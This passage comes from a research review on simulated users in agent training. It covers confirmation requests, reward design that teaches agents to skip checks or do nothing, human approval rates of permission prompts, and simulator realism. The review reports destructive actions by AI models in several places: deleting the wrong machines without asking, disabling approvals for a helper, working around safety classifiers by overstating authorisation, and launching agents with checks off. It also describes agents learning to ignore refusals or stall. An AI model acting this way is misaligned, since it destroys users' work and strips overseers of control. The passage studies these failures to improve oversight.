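Each figure is the share of missing details that the agent recovered. In the first two columns, the agent asks one question for each missing detail unless the user stops it. Training with impatient users had no clear advantage, even when the agent was tested with impatient users. This may be because the reward gave every missing detail the same weight. If the colour of a car counts as much as the number of people in the picture, the agent has little to gain from asking about one before the other.

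Training with an impatient user may also have made the agent stop asking questions sooner. When the agents were free to stop and were talking to a patient user, the one trained with the impatient user asked 4.8 fewer questions than there were missing details, compared with 1.9 fewer for the one trained with the patient user. This is one experiment on clarification, and neither agent had practised deciding when to stop, but the result fits the worry that an agent that learns to ask too little will keep doing so with users who would gladly have answered.

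### Users who lose their temper

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) created an impatient simulated user in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. This user stays in the conversation but responds to failures and delays with abuse, threats or demands to hurry up. Each provocation makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the user remains cynical for the rest of the conversation.

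Most of the five models they tested did somewhat worse with this user. On τ-bench, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 41.4% to 37.6% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 21.8% to 17.8%, while GPT-4.1 mini's barely changed, from 45.5% to 45.1%. On travel and restaurant booking tasks, Llama's fell from 62.6% to 47.5%. All the models apologised far more often, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed per task, and the delay could make the user even angrier. Agents also handed difficult users over to human staff so readily that the researchers removed the eight τ-bench tasks in which a hand-over was the correct result.

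The simulated user can become angry at a delay, which is defined as the agent not having finished the task after the user has supplied all the necessary information. A careful agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" at that point, so training with such a user could penalize the agent for a required check. Skipping the check does not affect τ-bench's score.

Shim and colleagues trained small models to imitate successful conversations instead of using reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on cooperative customers completed 85.1% of bookings with impatient ones. When the training data included several kinds of difficult customers, the model completed 89.6% and did slightly better with cooperative customers too. This suggests that examples of difficult users can make an agent steadier. The study didn't measure whether the agents asked for confirmation less often under pressure.

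### A five-dollar refund and a deleted database

Suppose an agent is 98% sure that it should issue a $5 refund, and equally sure that a database it is about to delete is an unused copy. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each question subtracts 0.05. Even if the user catches every mistake, asking can raise the expected reward by only 0.02 before the penalty, so the agent learns to skip both questions. If the developer lowers the penalty to 0.01, the agent learns to ask both, and it now bothers people about every small refund. No fixed penalty can teach it to ask about the deletion but not the refund, because both mistakes reduce the reward by the same amount.

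Now suppose everything is measured in money: the interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of time, a mistaken refund costs $5, and a mistaken deletion costs $100,000. With a 2% chance of a mistake in each case, the expected loss is 10 cents for the refund and $2,000 for the deletion, so the agent should ask only about the deletion. The price of a question is still flat, but it works because the loss now reflects the harm, in the same units as the price.

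*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) finds the same pattern as the small model of when to ask, for an agent that can act on stored information, verify it at a fixed penalty, or abstain. Suppose, for example, that the information is wrong one time in ten, the check is 90% reliable, and the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 0.2 for checking. The agent should act if the penalty for a mistake is below about 4, check if it is between 4 and 62, and abstain if it is higher. At very high stakes, even a positive result from an imperfect check leaves too much doubt. A quick "yes" from a distracted user may therefore be enough for a purchase but not for deleting a company's records.

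To train an agent this way, a developer has to know how bad each mistake would be. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this by turning each task into an optimisation problem. A solver calculates how much worse the agent's decision could be if a particular fact stayed unknown, and that difference is the value of asking about the fact. The same calculation could measure the harm from a wrong action in a planning or scheduling task, but it can't determine how much a customer would mind losing a flight.

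An agent can also estimate the value of a question as it works, as the one built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

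These estimates don't always help. *Ask Less, Ask Better* gave agents with a small question budget a filter based on the value of information. The filter blocked 20% of the requests it reviewed, and the average reward fell from 50.9 to 46.5. At an equal burden on the user, the version with the filter was still 4.6 points worse. A poor estimate of a question's value can evidently do more harm than a simple limit on questions.

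### Setting patience from data on people

Researchers mostly chose the values in these experiments themselves, such as 2 units per question or an α of 1.5. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) instead measured how long people take to check an agent's work. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first mistake, explained how to fix it, and waited for the agent to redo everything after it.

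Their model uses this pattern to decide when an agent should pause for a check. If the user last checked step i and will next check step j, the expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + R + T*(m − 1)]

- C is the time needed to check the work at step j
- D is the time spent searching from step i + 1 to the first mistake, at step m
- F is the time needed to explain the correction
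- R is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j
- T*(x) is the shortest expected time to finish from step x

The sum covers every step where the first mistake could occur. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total time.

One of their tasks, filling a shopping cart, has eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is about 41%. Catching it with a check at the halfway point saves the agent from redoing the last four steps, which takes 80 seconds. The check saves about 33 seconds on average, so it is worth making if it takes less time than that. This doesn't count the time saved by having fewer steps to search for the mistake. If each step were 99% reliable, the same check would save only about 3 seconds. A simulated user's patience should therefore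 depend on how reliable the agent is, and a setting chosen for one model may not suit its successor.

The researchers timed ten people in a pilot study to set the checking and searching times. They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

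This evidence is about confirmation, not clarification, and it covers only one kind of confirmation. The users reviewed steps that the agent had already taken and could redo, rather than giving permission for something irreversible. Six of each participant's seven trials also contained a mistake, which made checking more useful than it would be with a reliable agent.

The model counts only time, so it doesn't call for more careful checks on a payment than on a search if both take equally long to redo. Participants did care about the difference, and one wanted more checks for planning a trip than for adding groceries to a cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model and requiring checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

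Time doesn't fully explain when people stop answering, either. Pranav M R and colleagues let 76 people answer up to 15 questions about each picture they wanted an agent to create. The median over 456 rounds was three answers, whereas the formula for the impatient simulated user gives a median of ten when B is 15. People also stopped earlier with the better agent, after an average of 2.8 answers compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, although the better agent's questions were about 21 words longer. Its pictures still came out closer to the originals.

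The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough and continue while something important is missing. They propose a simulated user whose patience depends on what the agent still needs to know. A simulated user for confirmation could similarly tolerate a question before a payment but lose patience over one before a look-up, since the environment can detect which actions change something. Its patience would still need a realistic limit, and neither study measured how many requests for permission people will accept before they leave.

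## Approval rates, refusals and agents that stop checking or stop acting

Confirmation is pointless if the user approves everything, even if they never tire of being asked. The benefit of asking "Shall I cancel it?" depends on which actions the user refuses, and people refuse very few.

### Saying yes to everything, saying no at random

In the small model of when to ask, asking beats acting when:

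q(1 − a)(K + L) > (1 − q)bG + c

As before, q is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, a is the false approval rate, b is the false refusal rate, and c is the loss from asking itself.

If the user approves everything, the left side is zero. When there is no penalty for asking, asking and not asking earn the same reward on average, so training doesn't consistently favor either. Any small penalty, such as a per-turn discount, then favors skipping the check.

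Now suppose the user refuses a share r of all requests at random. A refusal of this kind gives the agent no information about whether the action was wrong, so it doesn't help the agent find a better one, and K, the value a refusal recovers, is 0. The value of asking becomes:

value of asking = (1 − r)[(1 − q)G − qL] − c

The expression in square brackets is the value of acting without asking. If it is positive, the agent loses part of it by asking. If it is negative, the agent does better by doing nothing. Asking is therefore never the best choice, and the agent learns to act without asking when little is at stake and to do nothing when a lot is. It may also learn to ignore a refusal. If the user refuses 20% of requests at random, an agent that asks once more after a "no" gets permission 96% of the time.

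Few developers would build such a user on purpose, but a checker with too little information can have a similar effect. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* used τ²-bench to test safeguards in which a second model reviewed each planned database change. The summary given to the second model left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so it rejected valid requests. Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the safeguards didn't reduce that share significantly.

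If the user refuses only wrong actions, asking is worthwhile whenever q(K + L) is larger than c. Suppose an action is wrong one time in ten, the user catches every mistake, and the agent then corrects it. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and each question subtracts 0.05, then asking earns 0.95 on average and acting without asking earns 0.90. Even so, GRPO can teach the agent not to ask.

In a group of eight attempts where four ask and four don't, there is about a 66% chance that none of the four unchecked actions is wrong. The attempts that asked then score 0.95 and the others score 1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the difference of 0.05 becomes an advantage of −1 for each attempt that asked and +1 for each that didn't. When one unchecked action is wrong, each attempt that asked gets only about +0.31. Over many groups, training pushes the agent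 away from asking, even though asking earns more on average. Without the division, training would push the agent toward asking.

### How often people refuse

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, it reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

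Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested how often people stop a bad command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

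The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful. Anthropic also published the results in support of replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which gave it an interest in showing that people check badly.

In the model's terms, the testers' false approval rate was about 86%. In the earlier example, where one action in ten was wrong and the penalty for asking was 0.2, asking was never the best option once that rate reached 80%. A simulated user that copied these testers would therefore give the agent in that example no reason to ask. But if the penalty were 0.01, asking would be best as long as the loss from a mistake was below about 10, and doing nothing would be best above that.

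A fixed price per question leaves out the cost of users catching fewer mistakes as a session goes on. In the earlier example, a database deletion has a 2% chance of being a $100,000 mistake, so asking saves $340 on average if the user catches 17% of mistakes, but only $100 if the user catches 5%. If 50 routine prompts caused that drop, each one cost nearly $5 in lost protection, about ten times the 50 cents of time it took to answer. This figure is rough because the drop may partly reflect which testers were still working after 50 prompts.

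People are much more critical of plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want, while the effect of a shell command may be hard to see. Users may also reject a sensible plan because they want something slightly different, so 39% isn't the share of plans that were wrong. But a simulated user with one approval rate for every kind of request wouldn't reproduce this large difference in how people respond.

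Many people also arrange to receive fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The impatient simulated users described earlier can get angry, run out of patience or leave, but they can't give standing permission, so an agent trained with them gets no practice in working out what such permission covers.

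### Three users with the same approval rate

The overall approval rate combines the agent's mistakes with the user's attention:

approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − b) + qa

An attentive user who receives 3% wrong requests and refuses all of them has an approval rate of 97%. So does an inattentive user who receives 20% wrong requests and approves 85% of those, since 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 is also 0.97. An erratic user who refuses 3% of requests at random has the same rate whatever the agent proposes. The table shows which behavior gives the agent the most reward with each user, again with a reward of 1 for a right action and a penalty of 0.2 per question. K is 1 for the attentive and inattentive users and 0 for the erratic one.

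| User | Requests that are wrong | Wrong requests approved | Approved actions that are wrong | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 3% | 0% | 0% | Act if L is below 5.7, otherwise ask |
| Inattentive | 20% | 85% | 17.5% | Act if L is below 4, otherwise do nothing |
| Erratic | 10% | 97% | 10% | Act if L is below 9, otherwise do nothing |

The attentive and inattentive users each stop three mistakes per hundred requests, so asking first improves on acting without asking by the same amount with either user. But the inattentive user approves another 17 mistakes per hundred, so a "yes" from that user is a poor reason to go ahead with anything dangerous.

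Part of the difference in the table arises because one agent makes far more mistakes than the other. If the same agent, wrong one time in ten, worked with both users, it should ask the attentive user whenever L is above 1, but asking the inattentive user would never be its best option.

Anthropic's two main figures are hard to reconcile using this formula. If people refused only wrong commands, and caught 13.6% of them, a refusal rate of 3% would mean that about 22% of all prompts were wrong. That seems too high given Anthropic's view that most prompts are routine and safe. People must be refusing many harmless commands, or catching everyday mistakes more often than the testers caught the planted one. A developer would need a sample of real requests, each labelled as right or wrong and paired with the user's decision, to set up a realistic simulated user.

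### Whether to copy inattentive people

If a developer makes simulated users as inattentive as real ones, the agent trains with the kind of users it will meet. It then has good reason to check its own work, because nobody else is likely to catch its mistakes. But it also learns that asking for confirmation achieves little, and if it stops asking, careful users lose the chance to object.

A developer can instead use an ideal approver, who catches every mistake and never blocks a right action. Asking is then clearly worthwhile, but the agent has little reason to get the plan right first, because when G and K are both 1, asking is worth 1 − c however often the plan is wrong. The approver that checks proposals against τ-bench's answer key also gives the agent little reason to do so.

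An agent that relies on such corrections does badly with real people. Suppose it is wrong one time in five, with a penalty of 9 for each mistake and 0.2 for each question. With the ideal approver, asking scores 0.8 on average. With users who miss as many mistakes as Anthropic's testers did, asking scores about −0.93, so the agent would do better to do nothing.

One remedy is to penalize refused proposals by setting K below G, so that the agent gets more reward for proposing the right action the first time. The patience budget in Drift-Bench++ has a similar effect.

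Training can also mix attentive and inattentive users. If half the simulated users catch every mistake and half miss mistakes as often as the testers did, the average false approval rate is about 43%. In the earlier example, asking is then the best option when L is between about 2.5 and 17.5. This works only if the agent can't tell the users apart. An agent that recognises inattentive users from a few quick replies could learn to skip checks only with them.

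A developer can also use the penalty for unapproved actions suggested earlier. If its size is P, asking beats acting when:

q(1 − a)(K + L) + P > (1 − q)bG + c

If the user approves everything, the condition reduces to P > c. The agent then has a reason to ask even if the simulated user is as inattentive as real people are. It also has a reason to be careful, because it bears the loss when the user approves a mistake.

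If the penalty applies to every change in the database, the agent will ask about every five-dollar refund, so the developer has to decide which actions need permission. Any question that gets a "yes" also avoids the penalty, even if it leaves out the price. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty either, so P makes doing nothing more attractive relative to acting without asking. None of the training experiments described so far tests this combination of an inattentive user and a penalty for unapproved actions.

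### When doing nothing scores well

Some tests reward inaction even when little is at stake. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks without looking up a ticket or knowing the rules, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Doing nothing works less often on the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty attempt passes 5 of the 115, because those five require neither a database change nor a particular answer.

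Under GRPO, doing nothing earns no advantage on a task where other attempts make the right change. An agent that can't yet tell which requests to refuse is at greater risk of learning to do nothing. On the airline tasks, it would earn an average of 0.38 by always stopping. If it always attempted a change, it would earn 0.62 times its chance of making a needed change correctly, which is more than 0.38 only if that chance is above about 61%. A weak agent could therefore learn to stop before it learns the policy. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, hand-overs instead became less frequent during training, but their agents had first learned from example conversations.

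A scoring rule can also reward an agent for handing over a customer. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses a language model as a judge on τ-bench and instructs it to count a transfer to a human as rejecting the customer. An agent that should refuse a cancellation and explain why can then pass by transferring the customer to an employee, who has to explain the refusal instead.

Mistakes in the answer key can have the opposite effect. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The dropped tasks include some whose answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids. Training on such a task would penalise the agent for correctly refusing and reward it for breaking the policy.

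*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* offers a simple way to separate these outcomes. It compares whether the task required a database change with whether the agent made one:

| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Change required | Correct action | Missed action |
| No change allowed | Forbidden action | Correct refusal |

Without safeguards, forbidden actions occurred in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. A language model that judged the transcripts passed all 11 forbidden actions that human reviewers had confirmed in a sample. In one of the study's examples, the agent made a cancellation that the policy ruled out, and the conversation ended politely. Developers who used such a judge as the reward would train their agent to please customers even when doing so broke the airline's policy.

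The comparison in the table caught all 11 without using a language model, but it is very coarse. If the task required a change, it counts any change as correct, even one to the wrong lamp, and it doesn't record whether the customer agreed. It also counts an empty reply as a correct refusal. Checking that the agent gave the right reason for refusing would fix that last problem.

### A simulated user who edits the files

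According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user, or "user model", that made conflicting edits while the agent worked instead of answering questions. OpenAI rewarded the agent for not reverting these edits.

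This avoids the problem of the approval rate. A program could compare the files before and after to see whether the edits survived, so the user doesn't have to notice a mistake or object to it. The agent learns that someone else may be working in the same place and that it should leave their work alone.

The reward, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't depend on whether the agent asks about a conflict. An agent could earn it by asking, by working around the edit, or by giving up on the task. OpenAI separately added instructions to the command-line program that tell the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. The training also appears to leave out users who would want their edits undone, for instance because the edits broke the program. An agent that has learned never to revert a user's edit might be slow to suggest doing so.

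OpenAI's test for the later GPT-5.6 shows that an agent can score well for preserving data and still fail many of its tasks. OpenAI gave the models difficult tasks and inserted user changes that they should not overwrite. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting the changes in 83% of cases, but it both avoided overwriting them and completed the task correctly in only 44%. In about 39% of cases, it preserved the user's work but failed the task. Some of those failures must be due to the difficulty of the tasks, but an agent that did nothing would have scored 100% for avoiding overwrites.

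OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwrites. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid them without such prompting, while also making the model more autonomous. GPT-5.5 scored 88% for avoidance, slightly higher than GPT-5.6, and the two models scored the same on the combined measure.

### Acting without asking in later models

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took destructive actions during OpenAI's own use of it. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model's eagerness to finish the task and partly to its tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

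A confirmation request would probably have prevented that mistake. The model knew it was substituting different machines, so an honest request would have named them, and the user objected when they found out.

Asking for confirmation wouldn't prevent every mistaken deletion, however. In July 2026, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* recorded reports from several developers who had lost files and whole databases. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said the file deletions happened when the model tried to redefine the location of a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI said this had happened in a handful of cases, with full access switched on and no protective sandbox. If the model had asked "Shall I delete the temporary directory?", a sensible user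 would have said yes. The user could have caught the mistake only by reading the command itself, a task Anthropic's testers did badly.

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. In the workplace simulations described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases when it had no written confirmation policy and in none when it had one. OpenAI recorded no destructive actions by GPT-6 Astra, with or without the policy. These rates count only destructive actions, so they don't show whether a model asked for confirmation, found a safe way to finish the task or did nothing. In a separate simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

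In one of the flagged cases, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. The model gave the helper every available permission across its connections to chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. The user had not agreed to give up those checks.

OpenAI also treats needless questions as a way of avoiding work. One of its evaluations for GPT-5.6 covers cases where the model asks for permission although it could already do the task and neither the policy nor any ambiguity requires a question. By that standard, an agent that has learned to ask about everything is also avoiding work. The evaluation measures whether a monitor can detect this behaviour from the model's reasoning, not how often it occurs.

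In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These workarounds and launches together made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

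These reports don't trace any of the incidents to a simulated user, and OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence explains part of its behaviour. But a training environment could detect overstated permission by keeping its own record of what the simulated user had approved, as Proactivity-Gym does. The agent would then gain nothing by claiming more approval than it was given.

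## How simulated users differ from people

Two research teams have had people play the customer in τ-bench, a role normally given to a language model. Both found that the models are more polite than people and can give a misleading picture of how well an agent works. Neither team measured replies to confirmation requests separately, so how people and models differ in answering "Shall I cancel it?" has to be inferred from related behaviour, such as how readily they object, notice a wrong detail or put up with being asked again.

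### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer across all 165 tasks. Each participant read a customer's instruction, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

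They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, which covers doubt, certainty, questions, and pushback such as "are you sure?"
- error reaction, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan
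- outcome calibration, or how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty
- evaluation, or how closely the model's survey ratings match people's

The first four scores are averages over several measured features. For each feature, the similarity is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) ÷ (model's value + people's value)

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, for a similarity of about 48. The outcome and evaluation scores are each 100 × (1 − error). The outcome error is the average gap in success rates across five difficulty levels, and the evaluation error is the average gap in ratings, scaled to a 0–1 range.

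| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

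DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31. The 92.7 for people measures how closely one group of participants resembled another, so it is a realistic upper limit. About two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from communication style and survey ratings, which have little to do with whether a customer would approve a wrong booking.

Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Fine-tuned simulators didn't close the gap with real people either. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that UserLM-8B, which was trained on real users' messages, generally came closer than other simulators to real users of chatbots. But a τ-bench customer also has to follow a detailed instruction, and the small model sometimes lost track of its role and introduced itself as the customer-service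 agent.

### An easier customer

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who tested only with that simulator would have seen a failure rate of 22% instead of 36%. The agent succeeded less often with the fine-tuned simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' poor instruction-following rather than realism.

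One example shows how complete answers make the simulated customer easier to deal with. A human participant who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, failed the identity check, tried again, and wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, needed three, all in full sentences. Its last message confirmed the return, repeated the order number and asked for the refund through PayPal. An agent that gets such complete answers has less need to include every detail when it asks for confirmation.

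The researchers also tried to make a simulator more realistic by prompting GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages dropped from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language fell from 1.3%, the same rate as people's, to 0.7%. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small test of one prompt, but it suggests that telling a simulator to be difficult isn't enough to make it difficult in the way people are.

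All these figures come from conversations with one agent. When the researchers repeated part of the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, five simulators kept roughly the same ranking, but no people took part in that round. People might well behave differently with an agent that asks more questions or makes other mistakes.

### Four simulators and four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o, the agent, had a success rate on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks that ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark during its training, so its greater ability may not account for the whole difference.

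They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Each person did four. The table gives the agent's success rate with each group.

| Participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
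| India | 46.2% | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5% | – | – |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | – | – |

The gap between the two American dialect groups was about 11 points overall and 19 points among the oldest participants. The overall gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the speakers of Standard American English in the study were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the gap could reflect differences between the groups other than dialect. The oldest African American group had only 22 members, about half the usual number. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

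Across all the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below its 50% with GPT-4o as the customer. The differences were larger at individual difficulty levels and went in both directions. On tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks that it had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0%. The average gap between simulated and human success rates across difficulty levels was 15.1 points. The gap was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the agent already served worse, and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

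Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs both to sort the tasks and to provide the simulator's results. An agent that can complete a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would make the task look impossible in simulation but not with people. The comparison between dialects is less open to this objection because both groups did the same tasks.

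The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With people, the customer was at fault in 62.2% of failures and the agent in 24.5%. With the simulator, the customer was at fault in 40.0% and the agent in 48.9%. Real customers misunderstand and forget things, and agents need to cope with that. But a participant who has just read that a stranger wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat may forget the thermostat more easily than someone who owns both. Part of the simulators' apparent advantage may therefore come from participants' difficulty playing a role.

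### Which differences matter for confirmation

Differences in politeness and sentence length matter little for confirmation, because a polite "no" stops a wrong cancellation as well as a rude one. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people. This could matter if the questions were about the proposed action, but the figures cover questions of every kind. When simulated users reveal too much too early, they mainly distort clarification, because the agent never has to ask for what it needs.

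Whether the user pushes back matters much more. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent asked a participant to confirm changes to an airline booking. The participant answered "No", then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task with GPT-4o as the simulated user, the agent said that a booking was for a round trip between Seattle and Dallas, not the New York to Chicago trip GPT-4o had asked about. GPT-4o apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

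The researchers chose this example to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often either reply occurs. Their index counts pushback by searching all of the customer's messages for phrases such as "are you sure?" and "you already asked", so it would probably miss a plain "No" to a confirmation request. Their measure of error reactions has a similar weakness, since it also covers every message and not just those that follow a mistake.

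Whether users notice a wrong detail is harder to assess. Seshadri and colleagues recorded how often the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method. This happened in 32.2% of conversations with the simulator and in 23% to 46% of those with people, depending on the group. A good confirmation request exposes this kind of mistake, but the study doesn't report whether the agent failed to ask first, asked without naming the wrong detail, or named it and got the customer's approval.

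### Simulators that object too much

Evidence from ordinary chats suggests that simulated users don't always agree with the chatbot. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's actual next message with one a simulator wrote at the same point. Another model judged whether the chatbot had been right. The table shows the share of replies that pushed back.

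| The chatbot's message | Real users | Main GPT simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Wrongly endorsed the user's position | 12.2% | 58.1% |
| Rightly challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrongly challenged the user's position | 23.8% | 48.8% |

Whether the chatbot was right strongly affected how the simulator responded but had little effect on people. The simulator even disputed claims it was supposed to believe. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, responding in the user's place, explained why the argument was wrong.

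The simulators here had different things to check from those in the τ-bench studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model can recognise bad physics from its training, but it hasn't learned an airline's baggage allowance or which booking a fictional customer meant. So a simulated user may catch general factual errors in a confirmation request more often than a person would, but accept wrong private details that a person would correct. In a smaller sample, the simulators also differed from each other, with Claude Opus 5.5 pushing back far more than people did and Claude Haiku 4.5 somewhat less.

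A confirmation request normally matches what the user wants, so it is more like an endorsement than a challenge. If the endorsement rates in the table applied to permission, the agent should ask in different cases with the simulator than with real users. Suppose, as in the small model of when to ask, that an action is wrong one time in ten, that a right action and a caught mistake are each worth 1, and that asking carries no penalty. With the simulator, asking is the best option when the loss from a mistake is between about 1.5 and 19. With real users, the range narrows to about 4.3 to 9.7. An agent trained with the simulator would therefore rely on confirmation in many cases where people's answers give too little protection.

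The figures are at best a rough guide here, because disputing a claim in a chat is different from refusing an action that has consequences. They also leave out users who stopped replying. The model that judged correctness came from the same family as the simulator, so the two may make some of the same factual errors.

### Customers who can really change their minds

The participants in both τ-bench studies were role-playing customers. Someone told to book a flight has no money at stake and no reason to decide against flying, so even the human results may understate how often real customers refuse.

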